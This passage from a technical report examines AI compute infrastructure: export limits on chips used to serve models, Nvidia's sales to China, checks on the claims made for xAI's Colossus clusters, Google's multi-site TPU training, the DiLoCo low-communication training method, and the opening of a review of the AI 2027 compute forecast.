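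The limit also restricts serving less than training because a company can divide serving among many places, for example by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centers. A training run divided this way would have to send its gradients over much slower connections. BIS partly accounts for this by adding up the TPP of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their workloads as one system. It is less clear whether ten separately rented sites count as linked if the customer's own software distributes requests among them.

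This may explain why AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of a SemiAnalysis report, predicts that Chinese labs could move training to China and run inference overseas. It also says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have already reached China. If that is right, those chips use more power than Colossus 2's computing equipment, and Chinese labs have less need to train models in foreign data centers.

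### Should the limits cover serving?

BIS argues that serving should be limited because running an advanced model can itself help a military or intelligence agency, for example with weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation. A country that already has such a model doesn't need to train it again to use it. But a limit of 12 million TPP can't prevent small operations. By the earlier estimate, 757 H100s could serve the 70-billion-parameter model to about 10,000 simultaneous users with long contexts, which would be plenty for one espionage campaign. The limit is more likely to matter for running very large models or offering them to millions of people.

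Reinforcement learning is a better reason to control serving hardware. A lab that can generate rollouts on H20s can save its faster chips for updating the model, so a rule that restricts only good training chips leaves part of training unrestricted. How much this matters depends on how much of the lab's work is decode, because pretraining still needs fast arithmetic.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, opposed giving up the Chinese market, calling it "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). At the time of the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's similar warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American chips. This argument is less convincing because Beijing has restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on US technology, so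 it is promoting domestic chips even when the United States allows sales.

There are also legal and practical objections. Lawyers at Gibson Dunn wrote in January that making chip exports depend on who uses a cloud service "approaches the boundary" of BIS's authority. The House had just passed a bill to give BIS clearer powers over remote access, but it was not yet law. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online stores and social networks. These can run on the same GPUs as language models, so a data center operator has to know what its customers use the chips for as well as how many they rent.

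### Sales to China in late 2026

Nvidia no longer sells the H20 or the H200, both Hopper-generation chips, to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said on November 17 that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper data center products there. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

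Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China approved its first deliveries in August. James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

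Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25. According to AsiaOne, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The stored chips equal 600,000 H100s by computing speed and about 860,000 by memory bandwidth. Their combined speed is more than seven times Epoch's estimate for Huawei's data center in Horinger. If Beijing lets them in, Chinese companies could use them for both training and serving without further shipments from Nvidia.

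## Colossus 1 and 2: checking two claims to the largest training cluster

Elon Musk has claimed world records for two AI training clusters in Memphis, Tennessee, both built by his company xAI. In September 2024 he called Colossus 1 the most powerful AI training system in the world, which was probably true at the time. On January 17, 2026, he called Colossus 2 the first gigawatt training cluster, but that claim was months too early. SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and now calls its AI business SpaceXAI.

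### Colossus 1 in September 2024

xAI built Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux factory. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*, quotes Musk's post of September 2, 2024, which announced a "100k H100 training cluster" finished in 122 days. xAI had trained its previous model, Grok-2, on only about 15,000 H100s and wanted the new cluster for Grok-3.

Apart from Colossus 1, the largest data center Epoch AI has identified from that time is Google's in Papillion, Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100e. Colossus 1 was about 25 percent larger. If Musk's chip count was right and Epoch's usual error range applies to Papillion, there was about an 86 percent chance that Colossus 1 was the larger of the two.

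That comparison depends on treating Papillion as a separate site. Google has other data centers around Omaha, which Data Center Richness groups together, and the group could have been larger than Colossus. But Musk called Colossus the most powerful "training system", which implies that the chips can work together on one training run. Epoch's estimate doesn't show how Google had connected its chips or whether they were training anything.

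xAI kept expanding the site, as these estimates from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* show:

| Date | GPUs | H100e | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 25,000 H100s | 25,000 | 35 MW |
| September 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | 139 MW |
| February 2025 | 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s | 200,000 | 278 MW |
| July 2025 | the same and 30,000 GB200s | 276,000 | 340 MW |
| September and October 2025 | the same | 209,000 | 268 MW |
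| November 2025 | the same | 276,000 | 340 MW |

The drop in the fall of 2025 came from limits on power and cooling. xAI had removed some of the site's chillers and added cooling towers, but a new substation wasn't yet connected to the building. Epoch therefore assumes that about a quarter of the computing capacity couldn't run, which a count of installed chips wouldn't show.

According to Epoch's figures, Amazon's New Carlisle data center passed Colossus 1 in June 2025, with 300,000 H100e. Three months later, SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* still described Colossus 1 as the largest "single-coherent cluster", excluding Google's training across several sites. Both claims can be right because Epoch ranks data centers whether or not a network connects their buildings.

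### What a mix of chips costs a training run

Colossus 1 has three types of GPU. The H100 and H200 train equally fast because they differ only in memory, while the GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast. If all 230,000 GPUs get equal shares of the batch in a synchronous run, the GB200s finish in 40 percent of the time and then wait for the rest. The cluster then trains as fast as 230,000 H100s, although its GPUs' combined speed equals that of 276,000, a loss of 17 percent. An MFU of 40 percent would fall to 33 percent.

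xAI could avoid much of this loss by giving each GB200 a larger share of the batch. That takes extra engineering, because the H100s and H200s usually come in servers of eight and the GB200s in racks of 72, so the best way to split the model is different for each. It would be simpler to leave the GB200s out of the run and use them for something else.

Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* presents the problem as much worse. Based on a report by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, the article concludes that xAI couldn't use the site to train Grok. It calls the effect of slow chips "exponential" at 220,000 GPUs. But the loss from mixing chips depends on the proportion of fast ones, not the total number. Mirae Asset counts only 20,000 GB200s, which would make the loss 12 percent.

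Size does matter for hardware failures, but a cluster with the same number of identical GPUs would have that problem too.

### Where the 11 percent figure comes from

The best-known evidence against Colossus 1 is a report that xAI's MFU was about 11 percent. It comes from an internal memo from the spring of 2026, which Business Insider first reported. According to 1001rss' repost of that story, *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*, an executive named Nicolls called training performance "embarrassingly low" in the memo and said the company planned to improve it significantly within two months.

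The Information got the 11 percent figure from a person who had seen the data in an internal memo. The figure covers "recent weeks" and applies to xAI as a whole, which had around 500,000 GPUs. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that most of xAI's competitors struggle to exceed 40 percent, but that 11 percent was appallingly low.

Tom's Hardware then applied the figure to Colossus 1 alone and wrote that 89 percent of its computing power was going to waste. That overstates the problem, since no company gets close to 100 percent. Compared with a good result of 40 percent, xAI was getting a little more than a quarter of the training it could have expected.

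The figure also probably doesn't describe Colossus 1. By April 2026, Epoch's estimates were 276,000 H100e for Colossus 1 and 556,000 for Colossus 2, so Colossus 1 had only a third of the total. Mirae Asset itself reported that xAI had moved its main training work to Colossus 2. If the move came before the weeks the memo covers, the 11 percent mostly describes Colossus 2. The two types of GPU there, the GB200 and the GB300, have the same 8-bit speed in Epoch's figures, so mixed chips can't explain the low result at that site.

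Idle time is another possible cause. The Information notes that training often comes in bursts, with quiet periods while researchers study the results. If the memo's average included idle time, GPUs that trained at 33 percent MFU for a third of the time would average 11 percent. The choice of peak speed could also be a cause, since a run that does its arithmetic in BF16 would appear half as efficient if xAI measured it against the FP8 peak.

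Software is another candidate. *xAI and 10X Training* (Costello, 2026) mentions claims that SpaceX is rewriting its training software to make it ten times faster. A tenfold increase from an MFU of 11 percent would be 110 percent, which is impossible, so part of the speedup would have to come from lower precision or less idle time. Costello's company, Ceramic, sells training software and reports an MFU of more than 80 percent on Nvidia's B200. But that test used a small model on eight GPUs, where there is no slow network between servers and failures are rare.

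Whatever the cause, such a low MFU would change the ranking of training clusters. If it applied to all of xAI's 832,000 H100e, they would do as much useful arithmetic as 229,000 H100e at 40 percent MFU, and Amazon had three times that smaller number at New Carlisle alone.

### Why SpaceXAI rented out Colossus 1

On May 6, 2026, SpaceXAI agreed to let its competitor Anthropic use all of Colossus 1. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) describes the site as a supercomputer with over 220,000 GPUs for "AI training, fine-tuning, inference, and high-performance computing workloads". Anthropic, however, wanted it for inference. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected 300 megawatts of capacity for subscribers to its Claude chatbot. Anthropic also doubled the usage limit of Claude Code, its coding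 tool.

A site with mixed chips is well suited to serving models, because Anthropic can run separate copies of a model on each type of chip. Tom's Hardware makes the same point and treats the lease as a way for Musk to profit from a cluster that had failed at training.

The evidence for that failure is weak. According to Epoch, xAI reported "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs" when the site reached 200,000 GPUs in February 2025. This was before the GB200s arrived, so xAI already had a very large group of GPUs with equal arithmetic speed and could have kept training on it.

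SpaceX is also renting out Colossus 2, its best training cluster, which has no such mixture of fast and slow chips, so a wish to get rid of a bad cluster doesn't fully explain the rentals. Anthropic's agreements cover computing at both sites, according to a passage of SpaceX's stock market filing quoted in cachecow's forum thread *SpaceX S-1*. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion per month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026. Wccftech's *SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 over its mish mash of GPUs* reports that Reflection, an AI start-up, is renting GB300s at Colossus 2 for $150 million per month.

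Both decisions were made for financial reasons. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its AI business had an operating loss of about $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. At the full rate, Anthropic alone pays $3.75 billion per quarter.

Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* puts Anthropic's share at roughly 325,000 GPUs. At that size, Anthropic would pay about $5.30 per GPU-hour. According to Bavto (2026), Google has agreed to pay $920 million per month for about 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. That is about $11.50 per GPU-hour, and the rate is probably higher because Google gets newer chips.

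SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said such deals pay back the investment in less than a year, but Bavto notes that Johnsen didn't say which costs this includes. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* suggests that SpaceX could recover its costs in under a month, but that estimate appears to cover only the buildings and their power and cooling. An earlier draft of the filing put construction costs at $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two parts of Colossus 2, which total 430 megawatts. That comes to about $1.2 billion, slightly less than one monthly payment from Anthropic. At Epoch's standard rate, the computing equipment would cost at least another $11 billion.

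Colossus 1's mixture of chips is probably part of why SpaceX gave up that site entirely rather than Colossus 2, which is newer and easier to train on. But SpaceX could also earn more by leasing the GPUs to Anthropic, which needed serving capacity, than it expected to gain by keeping them for Grok, so the lease doesn't show that Colossus 1 was unfit for training.

### Colossus 2 in January 2026

Musk's second claim is easier to check because a gigawatt is a definite amount. There are three figures for the site in January 2026, and all are far below it:

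- SpaceX's filing gives 210 megawatts for the first 110,000 GB200s.
- Epoch AI estimates 239 megawatts of IT power.
- Epoch also estimated a cooling capacity of about 350 megawatts, as Tom's Hardware reported at the time.

The cooling figure is higher probably because xAI was installing equipment for GPUs that weren't running yet. On January 13, four days before the claim, a satellite image showed one new array of large fans almost complete and two more under construction. Even if xAI had been using all 350 megawatts of cooling, the site would have had only about a third of a gigawatt.

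Colossus 2 wasn't the largest AI data center that month either. It had 278,000 H100e, compared with 471,000 at New Carlisle. If New Carlisle had as much computing capacity per megawatt then as it does now, its computing equipment was using about 600 megawatts.

By Epoch's estimate, Colossus 2 did come close to a gigawatt of IT power about five months after Musk's announcement. By April 6, SpaceX had added a second group of 110,000 GPUs, this time GB300s, and the estimate rose to 490 megawatts. It reached 946 megawatts on June 15, after SpaceX added at least 220,000 more GB300s. Epoch checked this figure against the site's cooling equipment, which could support about 850 megawatts, and its gas turbines, which could supply about 900.

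Epoch AI has been fairly accurate about the site's growth. In 2025, it projected that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and its estimate for the end of November is 1.475 million. SemiAnalysis was impressed by the speed of construction, calculating that xAI had installed 200 megawatts of cooling in six months, while Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had taken 15 months to build as much.

### What "gigawatt" could mean

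SpaceXAI doesn't appear to have responded directly to Epoch's estimate, but SpaceX repeated the claim in its June filing, calling itself the first company to deploy "a coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". The filing's definitions make the claim easier to defend.

SpaceX defines "gigawatt-scale" as "designed to generate, transmit, or consume approximately one gigawatt or more", so a site designed for that much power can qualify before it has any working GPUs. Colossus 2 would have qualified in January, since Epoch projects that it will have 1,531 megawatts of IT power when the third building is finished in early 2027. Any other site with plans of that size would also qualify, so SpaceX would have to show that it was the first to start operating one.

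The claim could also refer to both sites together. SpaceX describes Colossus 2 as "part of" its gigawatt-scale cluster and reports about 1.0 gigawatt for Colossus 1 and 2 combined on March 31, 2026. The table shows the power in megawatts under different readings of the claim. The figures with overhead use Epoch's usual factor of 1.4 for cooling and other losses.

| Reading | January 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
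|---|---|---|---|
| GPU servers at Colossus 2 | 210 | 430 | about 830 |
| IT power at Colossus 2 | 239 | 490 | 946 |
| Colossus 2 with overhead | 335 | 686 | 1,324 |
| IT power at both sites | 579 | 830 | 1,286 |
| Both sites with overhead | 811 | 1,162 | 1,800 |

None of these readings gives a gigawatt in January. In April, only the most generous reading does, and it counts Colossus 1 and 2 as a single cluster. By June, Anthropic was using all of Colossus 1, so it makes little sense to include that site in a cluster for training Grok.

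SpaceX reported 1.0 gigawatt for the end of March, more than the 830 megawatts of IT power that Epoch estimated for about the same time. SpaceX calculates its figure by multiplying the number of installed GPUs by the power each one can draw, including a share of the power for other computing equipment but not for cooling. It says that this "does not represent actual power consumption or utilization". The difference could come from GPUs that SpaceX had installed but not yet turned on. SpaceX's next figure is closer to Epoch's. The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* cites 1.4 gigawatts from the company's second-quarter report, 9 percent more than Epoch's estimate for June.

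Amazon's New Carlisle site may have reached a gigawatt before Colossus 2. It had 686,000 H100e in March 2026, or about 870 megawatts of IT power at its current density. Epoch multiplies IT power by 1.2 to account for Amazon's overhead, so the whole facility would have had slightly over a gigawatt of capacity. Colossus 2 passed that level sometime between April and mid-June. The margin is small compared with the errors in such estimates, and the figures don't show whether Amazon's chips were all in one cluster.

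The order is no clearer for IT power alone. Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle ahead of Colossus 2 in early November and reversed the ranking at the end of the month, but that doesn't show which site reached the threshold first.

### Is Colossus 2 one training cluster?

SpaceX's definition of an "AI training cluster" is broad too. It covers any integrated system used for "training and running" advanced models, so a site could qualify even if it mostly served users. The filing doesn't define "coherent". SpaceX probably means that one network connects all the GPUs, which would let them work on a single training run. But the filing also calls Colossus 2's first 110,000 GPUs its "first cluster" and the next 110,000 its second.

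The GB200s and GB300s could work together without much waiting because their 8-bit speeds are the same, though Tom's Hardware is wrong to describe every GPU at the site as identical. The bigger obstacle is that several companies use them. Of the roughly 580,000 GPUs implied by the November estimate from Epoch AI, other companies appear to rent about 230,000:

- **Anthropic** rents about 105,000 GPUs there, if it has 325,000 in total and 220,000 of them are at Colossus 1.
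- **Google** has contracted for about 110,000. They are probably at Colossus 2, since Anthropic has all of Colossus 1.
- **Reflection** has about 18,000, if it pays the same price per GPU as Google.

That leaves about 350,000 GPUs, or 890,000 H100e, for SpaceXAI and Cursor, which also trains models at the site. This is slightly more than New Carlisle's 818,000 H100e but less than Stargate Abilene's 1.02 million. The estimate is rough, and Measured AI also lists the US government as a user of SpaceX's computing capacity.

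SpaceXAI can't use all of the remaining GPUs for training either. In March 2026, about 117 million people used Grok's AI features. Because Colossus 1 is rented out, Colossus 2 probably does some of the computing for these features.

SpaceX wrote in June that Colossus 2 was training its next models, including Grok-5, but did not say how many GPUs the run used. At the per-GPU interruption rate of Meta's Muse Wonder runs, a run on all 350,000 GPUs would stop every 8 minutes. Unless SpaceXAI can continue through most failures without a full restart, its largest training run probably uses only a fraction of the site's GPUs.

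## Google's million-chip cluster and training across several sites

In April 2026, Google announced that it could connect more than a million TPU 8t chips in a single training cluster. That is nearly twice as many chips as Colossus 2 has, but Google's would be spread over several data centers. If linked sites count as one cluster, Google may be able to claim the largest. However, Google announced a networking capability rather than a completed cluster.

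### Three sizes and three networks

Google gave three sizes, each of which depends on a different network:

| | TPU 8t chips | Network | Peak FP4 speed | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superpod | 9,600 | scale-up | 121 exaFLOP/s | 31,000 |
| Virgo fabric | 134,000 | scale-out, within one data center | about 1,690 exaFLOP/s | 427,000 |
| Multi-site cluster | over 1 million | links between data centers | about 12,600 exaFLOP/s | 3.2 million |

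(The last column assumes that the chip is half as fast in FP8 as in FP4.)

The superpod is the most tightly connected of the three, and Jouppi and colleagues call each pod a supercomputer. Virgo can join about 14 superpods (134,400 chips). Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) write in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* that Google connects more chips than this by using a network called Jupiter in addition to Virgo. Jupiter also connects the chips to storage. A million chips would need at least eight Virgo fabrics. In *What’s next in Google AI infrastructure*, Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) give similar limits for Nvidia's GPUs, with 80,000 in one data center and 960,000 across several sites.

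Google doesn't use the word "cluster" consistently. Gupta and Mugazambi write that Google extends training "beyond a single cluster", but in the next sentence they put the million chips in "a single training cluster". Vahdat more carefully describes "up to a million chips in a single logical cluster". He also promises "near-linear scaling", which would make a million chips train almost 100 times as fast as 10,000. He gives no measurement to support this.

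All three sizes are design limits, published when Google was still telling customers that the TPU 8t would be available soon. Google has already used older pods of nearly 9,600 chips, with 8,960 and 9,216, but there is no such precedent for the larger sizes. Lin (2026), in *Google scales TPU systems to 1 million chips*, reports that in September Google described the same progression from clusters to multiple data centers, along with the accompanying power constraints.

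Epoch AI's estimates show how much Google would have to build. In June 2026, its New Albany and Columbus sites each had about half the capacity of a full Virgo fabric. A million TPU 8t chips would equal about a sixth of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing speed to power, the chips would need 2.7 gigawatts of IT power, more than twice what Colossus 2 has.

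### 1,700 exaFLOP/s and El Capitan

Google advertises "over 1.7K ExaFlops" for a full Virgo fabric. The arithmetic nearly supports this:

134,000 chips × 12.6 petaFLOP/s = 1,688 exaFLOP/s

Fourteen complete superpods would reach 1,693 exaFLOP/s, so "over" is a slight exaggeration. Precision makes a bigger difference, because the figure is for FP4 and the same chips would peak at about 840 exaFLOP/s in FP8. At an MFU of 40 percent, about 340 exaFLOP/s of that would go into the model's own arithmetic.

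Google made a more misleading comparison in 2025, when it introduced the previous TPU, Ironwood. A pod of 9,216 Ironwood chips has a theoretical peak of 42.5 exaFLOP/s. Google said this was more than 24 times the power of El Capitan, then the world's fastest scientific supercomputer at 1.742 exaFLOP/s. Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* notes that Google's figure is for FP8 and El Capitan's is for FP64. El Capitan's figure is also a measured benchmark result rather than a theoretical peak.

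An FP64 number has about 16 significant decimal digits, and an FP8 number has about one. Multiplying FP64 numbers takes much more circuitry, so a chip can do far fewer of these operations per second. Some scientific simulations need the extra digits because each step starts from the result of the last, so small errors can grow. Training tolerates rounding much better, as R&D World explains in an article that calls Google's comparison "fundamentally misleading". One reason is that the gradient from any batch is already only a rough estimate.

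El Capitan can also calculate in FP8. TechRadar's *Google says that its AI behemoth is 24x faster* cites the analyst Timothy Prickett Morgan, who puts its FP8 peak at 87.4 exaFLOP/s, about twice that of an Ironwood pod. He also estimates that El Capitan cost $14 to build per teraFLOP/s of 16-bit speed, against $21 for the Ironwood pod. The two can't be compared in FP64, because the TPU's matrix units don't support it.

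A full Virgo fabric would be faster than El Capitan, but by much less than the headline figures suggest. Dividing 1,688 by 1.742 gives a ratio of nearly 1,000. In FP8, the ratio is about 10. Neither number describes how the two would compare in a simulation that needs FP64 throughout. (Some scientific programs can do most of their work at low precision and then correct the result. Prickett Morgan says a benchmark of this kind runs about ten times as fast as the all-FP64 version.)

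### What crosses the link between sites

Light takes about 5.6 ms to travel through 700 miles of optical fiber, roughly the distance between Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. That delay is thousands of times as long as an exchange between neighboring chips. It rules out some ways of dividing a model between sites but hardly affects others.

Splitting each layer's matrices between the sites would make training far too slow. The 70-billion-parameter example model needs four exchanges in each of its 80 layers, so a forward pass would spend 1.8 seconds waiting for signals to travel between the sites. An entire training step on 16,384 H100s takes about 1 second. Spreading the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over both sites would cause similar delays.

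Pipeline parallelism puts the first 40 layers at one site and the rest at the other, so a list of 8,192 values has to cross only once in each direction for each token. That still adds up to about 260 GB each way for a batch of 16 million tokens.

Data parallelism, in which each site trains complete copies of the model, sends less data between sites. Each site first averages the gradients of its own copies, so only one gradient crosses in each direction per step. For the example model, that gradient is 140 GB in 16-bit form, regardless of batch size. The delay of one or two crossings adds about 1 percent to the step time.

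Suppose each site has 16,384 H100s, a step takes 1 second, and the exchange can overlap with the 0.7 seconds of the backward pass. The link's bandwidth then determines how much of the time the GPUs can work:

| Link between the sites | Time to send 140 GB | Time per step | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Gbit/s | 224 s | 224 s | 0.4% |
| 100 Gbit/s | 11.2 s | 11.5 s | 9% |
| 800 Gbit/s | 1.4 s | 1.7 s | 59% |
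| 1,600 Gbit/s | 0.7 s | 1.0 s | nearly 100% |

The fastest link in the table has only as much bandwidth as the scale-out connections of four H100s, yet it would nearly double the training speed of a 16,384-GPU cluster. A real link would need some spare capacity, because each site must average its own gradients before sending them.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train this way. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, so its gradient is almost ten times as large. Each token uses only 37 billion of them, so a step on the same GPUs would take about half as long. The link would have to carry about 29,000 Gbit/s. Larger batches reduce the required bandwidth by lengthening the step, but beyond some size they add little to what the model learns from each step.

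### Google's Gemini runs

Google has trained models across data centers since at least 2023. *Gemini* (2023) reports that the company used TPU v4 pods in several data centers to train Gemini Ultra, its largest model at the time. Google split the model only within pods and used data parallelism between them. Jouppi and colleagues give a goodput of 97 percent for Gemini 1.0, the generation that included Ultra.

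Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several 8,960-chip pods of TPU v5p in more than one data center. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), training was still synchronous, but a hardware failure no longer stopped the whole run for long. The software drops the affected group of chips, and the run resumes after tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more, at about 97 percent of its normal speed until the group returns. Goodput was 93 percent. The recovery time is close to the half minute that a run on a million GPUs at Prometheus would need.

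Google hasn't published the number of pods, but it can be estimated very roughly from hardware failures, which interrupted the run "multiple times per hour". Assuming three interruptions an hour, the run would have used about 140,000 chips if TPUs fail as often as the GPUs in Meta's Muse Wonder runs. If each chip fails once a year, a rate that Google researchers later used in simulations, the run would have used only about 26,000 chips, or three pods.

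The distance between the data centers is also unknown. Jouppi and colleagues write that Google can train across "multiple regions", which suggests that the data centers weren't all on one campus. The Gemini runs are still the best evidence that linked sites can work as one training cluster, because Google trained major models across such sites.

### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Microsoft makes a similar claim about Fairwater, but with less evidence. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) introduced the Atlanta site and said that a dedicated network, the AI WAN, connects it to the Wisconsin site and to older AI supercomputers. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* puts the two sites roughly 700 miles apart and calls the project an "architectural experiment".

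Within a site, Microsoft's design can connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs in one network, at 800 Gbit/s per GPU. Two of those connections would match the 1,600 Gbit/s link in the example. Microsoft has reported the length of its fiber network, 120,000 miles, but not the bandwidth between Wisconsin and Atlanta.

Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* quotes Alistair Speirs, a general manager at the company, describing "a network of sites supporting that one job", but doesn't name a model that Microsoft trained this way. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud division, says companies need to train across regions but "nobody's really run into that problem yet". Google's Gemini reports contradict him, unless he means only runs larger than Google's.

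Microsoft accepts the risk of a slow link because no single location offers enough land and power. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes the same constraint across the industry. Meta is also preparing for longer distances, and *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) describes regional networks that extend beyond the links Meta uses at Prometheus.

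The Fairwater network is useful even if no single run spans both sites. Microsoft says it can assign pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation to different sites. Reinforcement learning is especially well suited to this, as Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run showed.

### Training with less communication

Companies could avoid building such links if the sites exchanged less data. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method from Google DeepMind, lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then combine the changes to their parameters and continue training from the result.

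Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe a newer version that works as follows:

1. The software divides the parameters into 24 fragments of roughly equal size.
2. At every step, the sites send one fragment to a program that merges their changes, so each fragment gets its turn every 24 steps.
3. The sites keep training while the data travel, and the merged fragment can arrive two steps later.
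4. If a site is slow or has failed, the program merges the changes from the others without waiting for it.

Sending one fragment per step in 4-bit form would cut the bandwidth the example model needs between two sites from 1,600 Gbit/s to about 12. In a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model at eight data centers, the requirement fell from 198 Gbit/s to 0.84. The method reduced it by a factor of about 60, and compressing the data to 4 bits reduced it by another factor of four. In a smaller test model, 4-bit compression raised the error by only 0.09 percent, but 2-bit compression raised it by 32 percent.

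The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s were enough and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large conventional run would reserve much more bandwidth.

The loss in quality was small. Douillard reports average benchmark scores of 64.1 percent for the new method and 64.4 percent for ordinary data parallelism. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the new method scored 0.2 points higher on text and 0.9 points lower on images. A 5-billion-parameter model scored 2.1 points lower on images, but a 2-billion-parameter model trained on far more text and images than the others scored slightly higher on both. After further training, another 5-billion-parameter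 model scored nearly three points lower on a knowledge test and almost 12 points higher on math, so some of these differences are probably noise. Frontier models can be more than a hundred times as large as any of these, and Douillard and colleagues have only indirect evidence that the method works as well at that size.

The results for a million chips come from simulations, while the real experiments used on the order of a thousand. With 1.2 million simulated chips in eight groups, goodput was 88 percent. Douillard's article compares this with 27 percent for conventional training, but in that baseline, training stops until repairs are made after each failure. A run that can continue with fewer chips, as Gemini 2.5's did, reached 58 percent.

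The simulations also use a pessimistic hardware failure rate of one per chip per year, or one every 8,760 chip-hours. Meta's rate for Muse Wonder was one every 47,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a million chips would fail about as often as 186,000 chips in the simulations. In simulations of about that many chips, goodput is 80 to 88 percent with the Gemini 2.5 method and 96 to 98 percent with eight separate groups. Ordinary synchronous training on a million chips may therefore be feasible if the links are fast enough.

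Other researchers are trying to improve DiLoCo. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes the original method's synchronization as still "bandwidth-heavy" and sensitive to slow machines. Its alternative synchronizes sites only approximately, and it worked about as well as the original in tests with models of up to about a billion parameters.

### One cluster or several?

The best argument for counting linked sites as one cluster is that a training cluster is useful because its chips can work on the same model. Google's linked sites have done this with 93 percent goodput. Counting only single sites would exclude the Gemini runs but include buildings where many separate customers rent GPUs. It would also favor companies that could get a lot of power in one place, which has little to do with how they train.

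The argument for counting each site separately is that linked sites can do less than one site with the same number of chips. They can't split a layer of a model between them, and a link that is fast enough for one model may be far too slow for another. With DiLoCo, an ordinary internet connection can be enough for training across sites. If such a connection made two data centers one cluster, a company could count nearly every accelerator it owns, and "largest cluster" would mean little more than "most chips". Outsiders also can't measure the bandwidth of the fiber between two sites.

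The choice can change the ranking:

| What counts as one cluster | Largest | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on one scale-up network | Google's TPU 8t superpod | 31,000 |
| All chips at one site | Colossus 2 | 1.475 million |
| Linked sites, if Google builds its maximum | Google | 3.2 million |

Google is far ahead on the first measure. Even an Ironwood pod has more than 21,000 H100e, while one of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks has about 180. On the second measure, a full Virgo fabric would be smaller than each of the five largest data centers in Epoch's November ranking.

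The ranking of existing linked sites is uncertain. The two Fairwater sites together have less than 1.54 million H100e, because Atlanta has 769,000 and Wisconsin, which wasn't among the five largest sites, has fewer. Their total could exceed that of Colossus 2 only if Wisconsin were nearly as large as Atlanta. But counting Colossus 1 together with Colossus 2 would bring SpaceX's total to 1.75 million, although Anthropic is using Colossus 1. Google's total, if its data centers were counted together in the same way, may well be larger.

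A stricter rule would count only chips that have worked on the same training run. For Gemini 2.5, that means at least two pods, or 17,920 chips, based on the published description. Their combined peak BF16 speed equals that of about 8,300 H100s.

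## The AI 2027 compute forecast: from chip totals to training runs

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025. Its hardware figures come from a supplement, Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025). To get from chips to AI progress, Dean estimated how many AI chips the world would have, what share the leading company would use, what it would use them for and how much that would speed up its research. All of these estimates except the effect on research can be checked against later data.

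### The world's chips and the leading company's share

Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or 2.25 times per year. A factor of 1.35 comes from faster chips of the same size, and 1.65 from producing more chips. Dean thought the supply of HBM and advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, would limit production. Capacity for both could double each year, but Dean lowered the growth rate because newer designs are harder to make.

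The forecast uses OpenAI as its example of a leading company. It projects that OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing power will rise from 5 percent at the end of 2024 to 20 percent at the end of 2027. Combined with the growth in chips, this would multiply the company's computing power by about 3.4 each year.

The table compares the forecast with later figures, mostly from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Dean gives two slightly different spending forecasts for each year.

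| | Dean's figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, about 16 million running |
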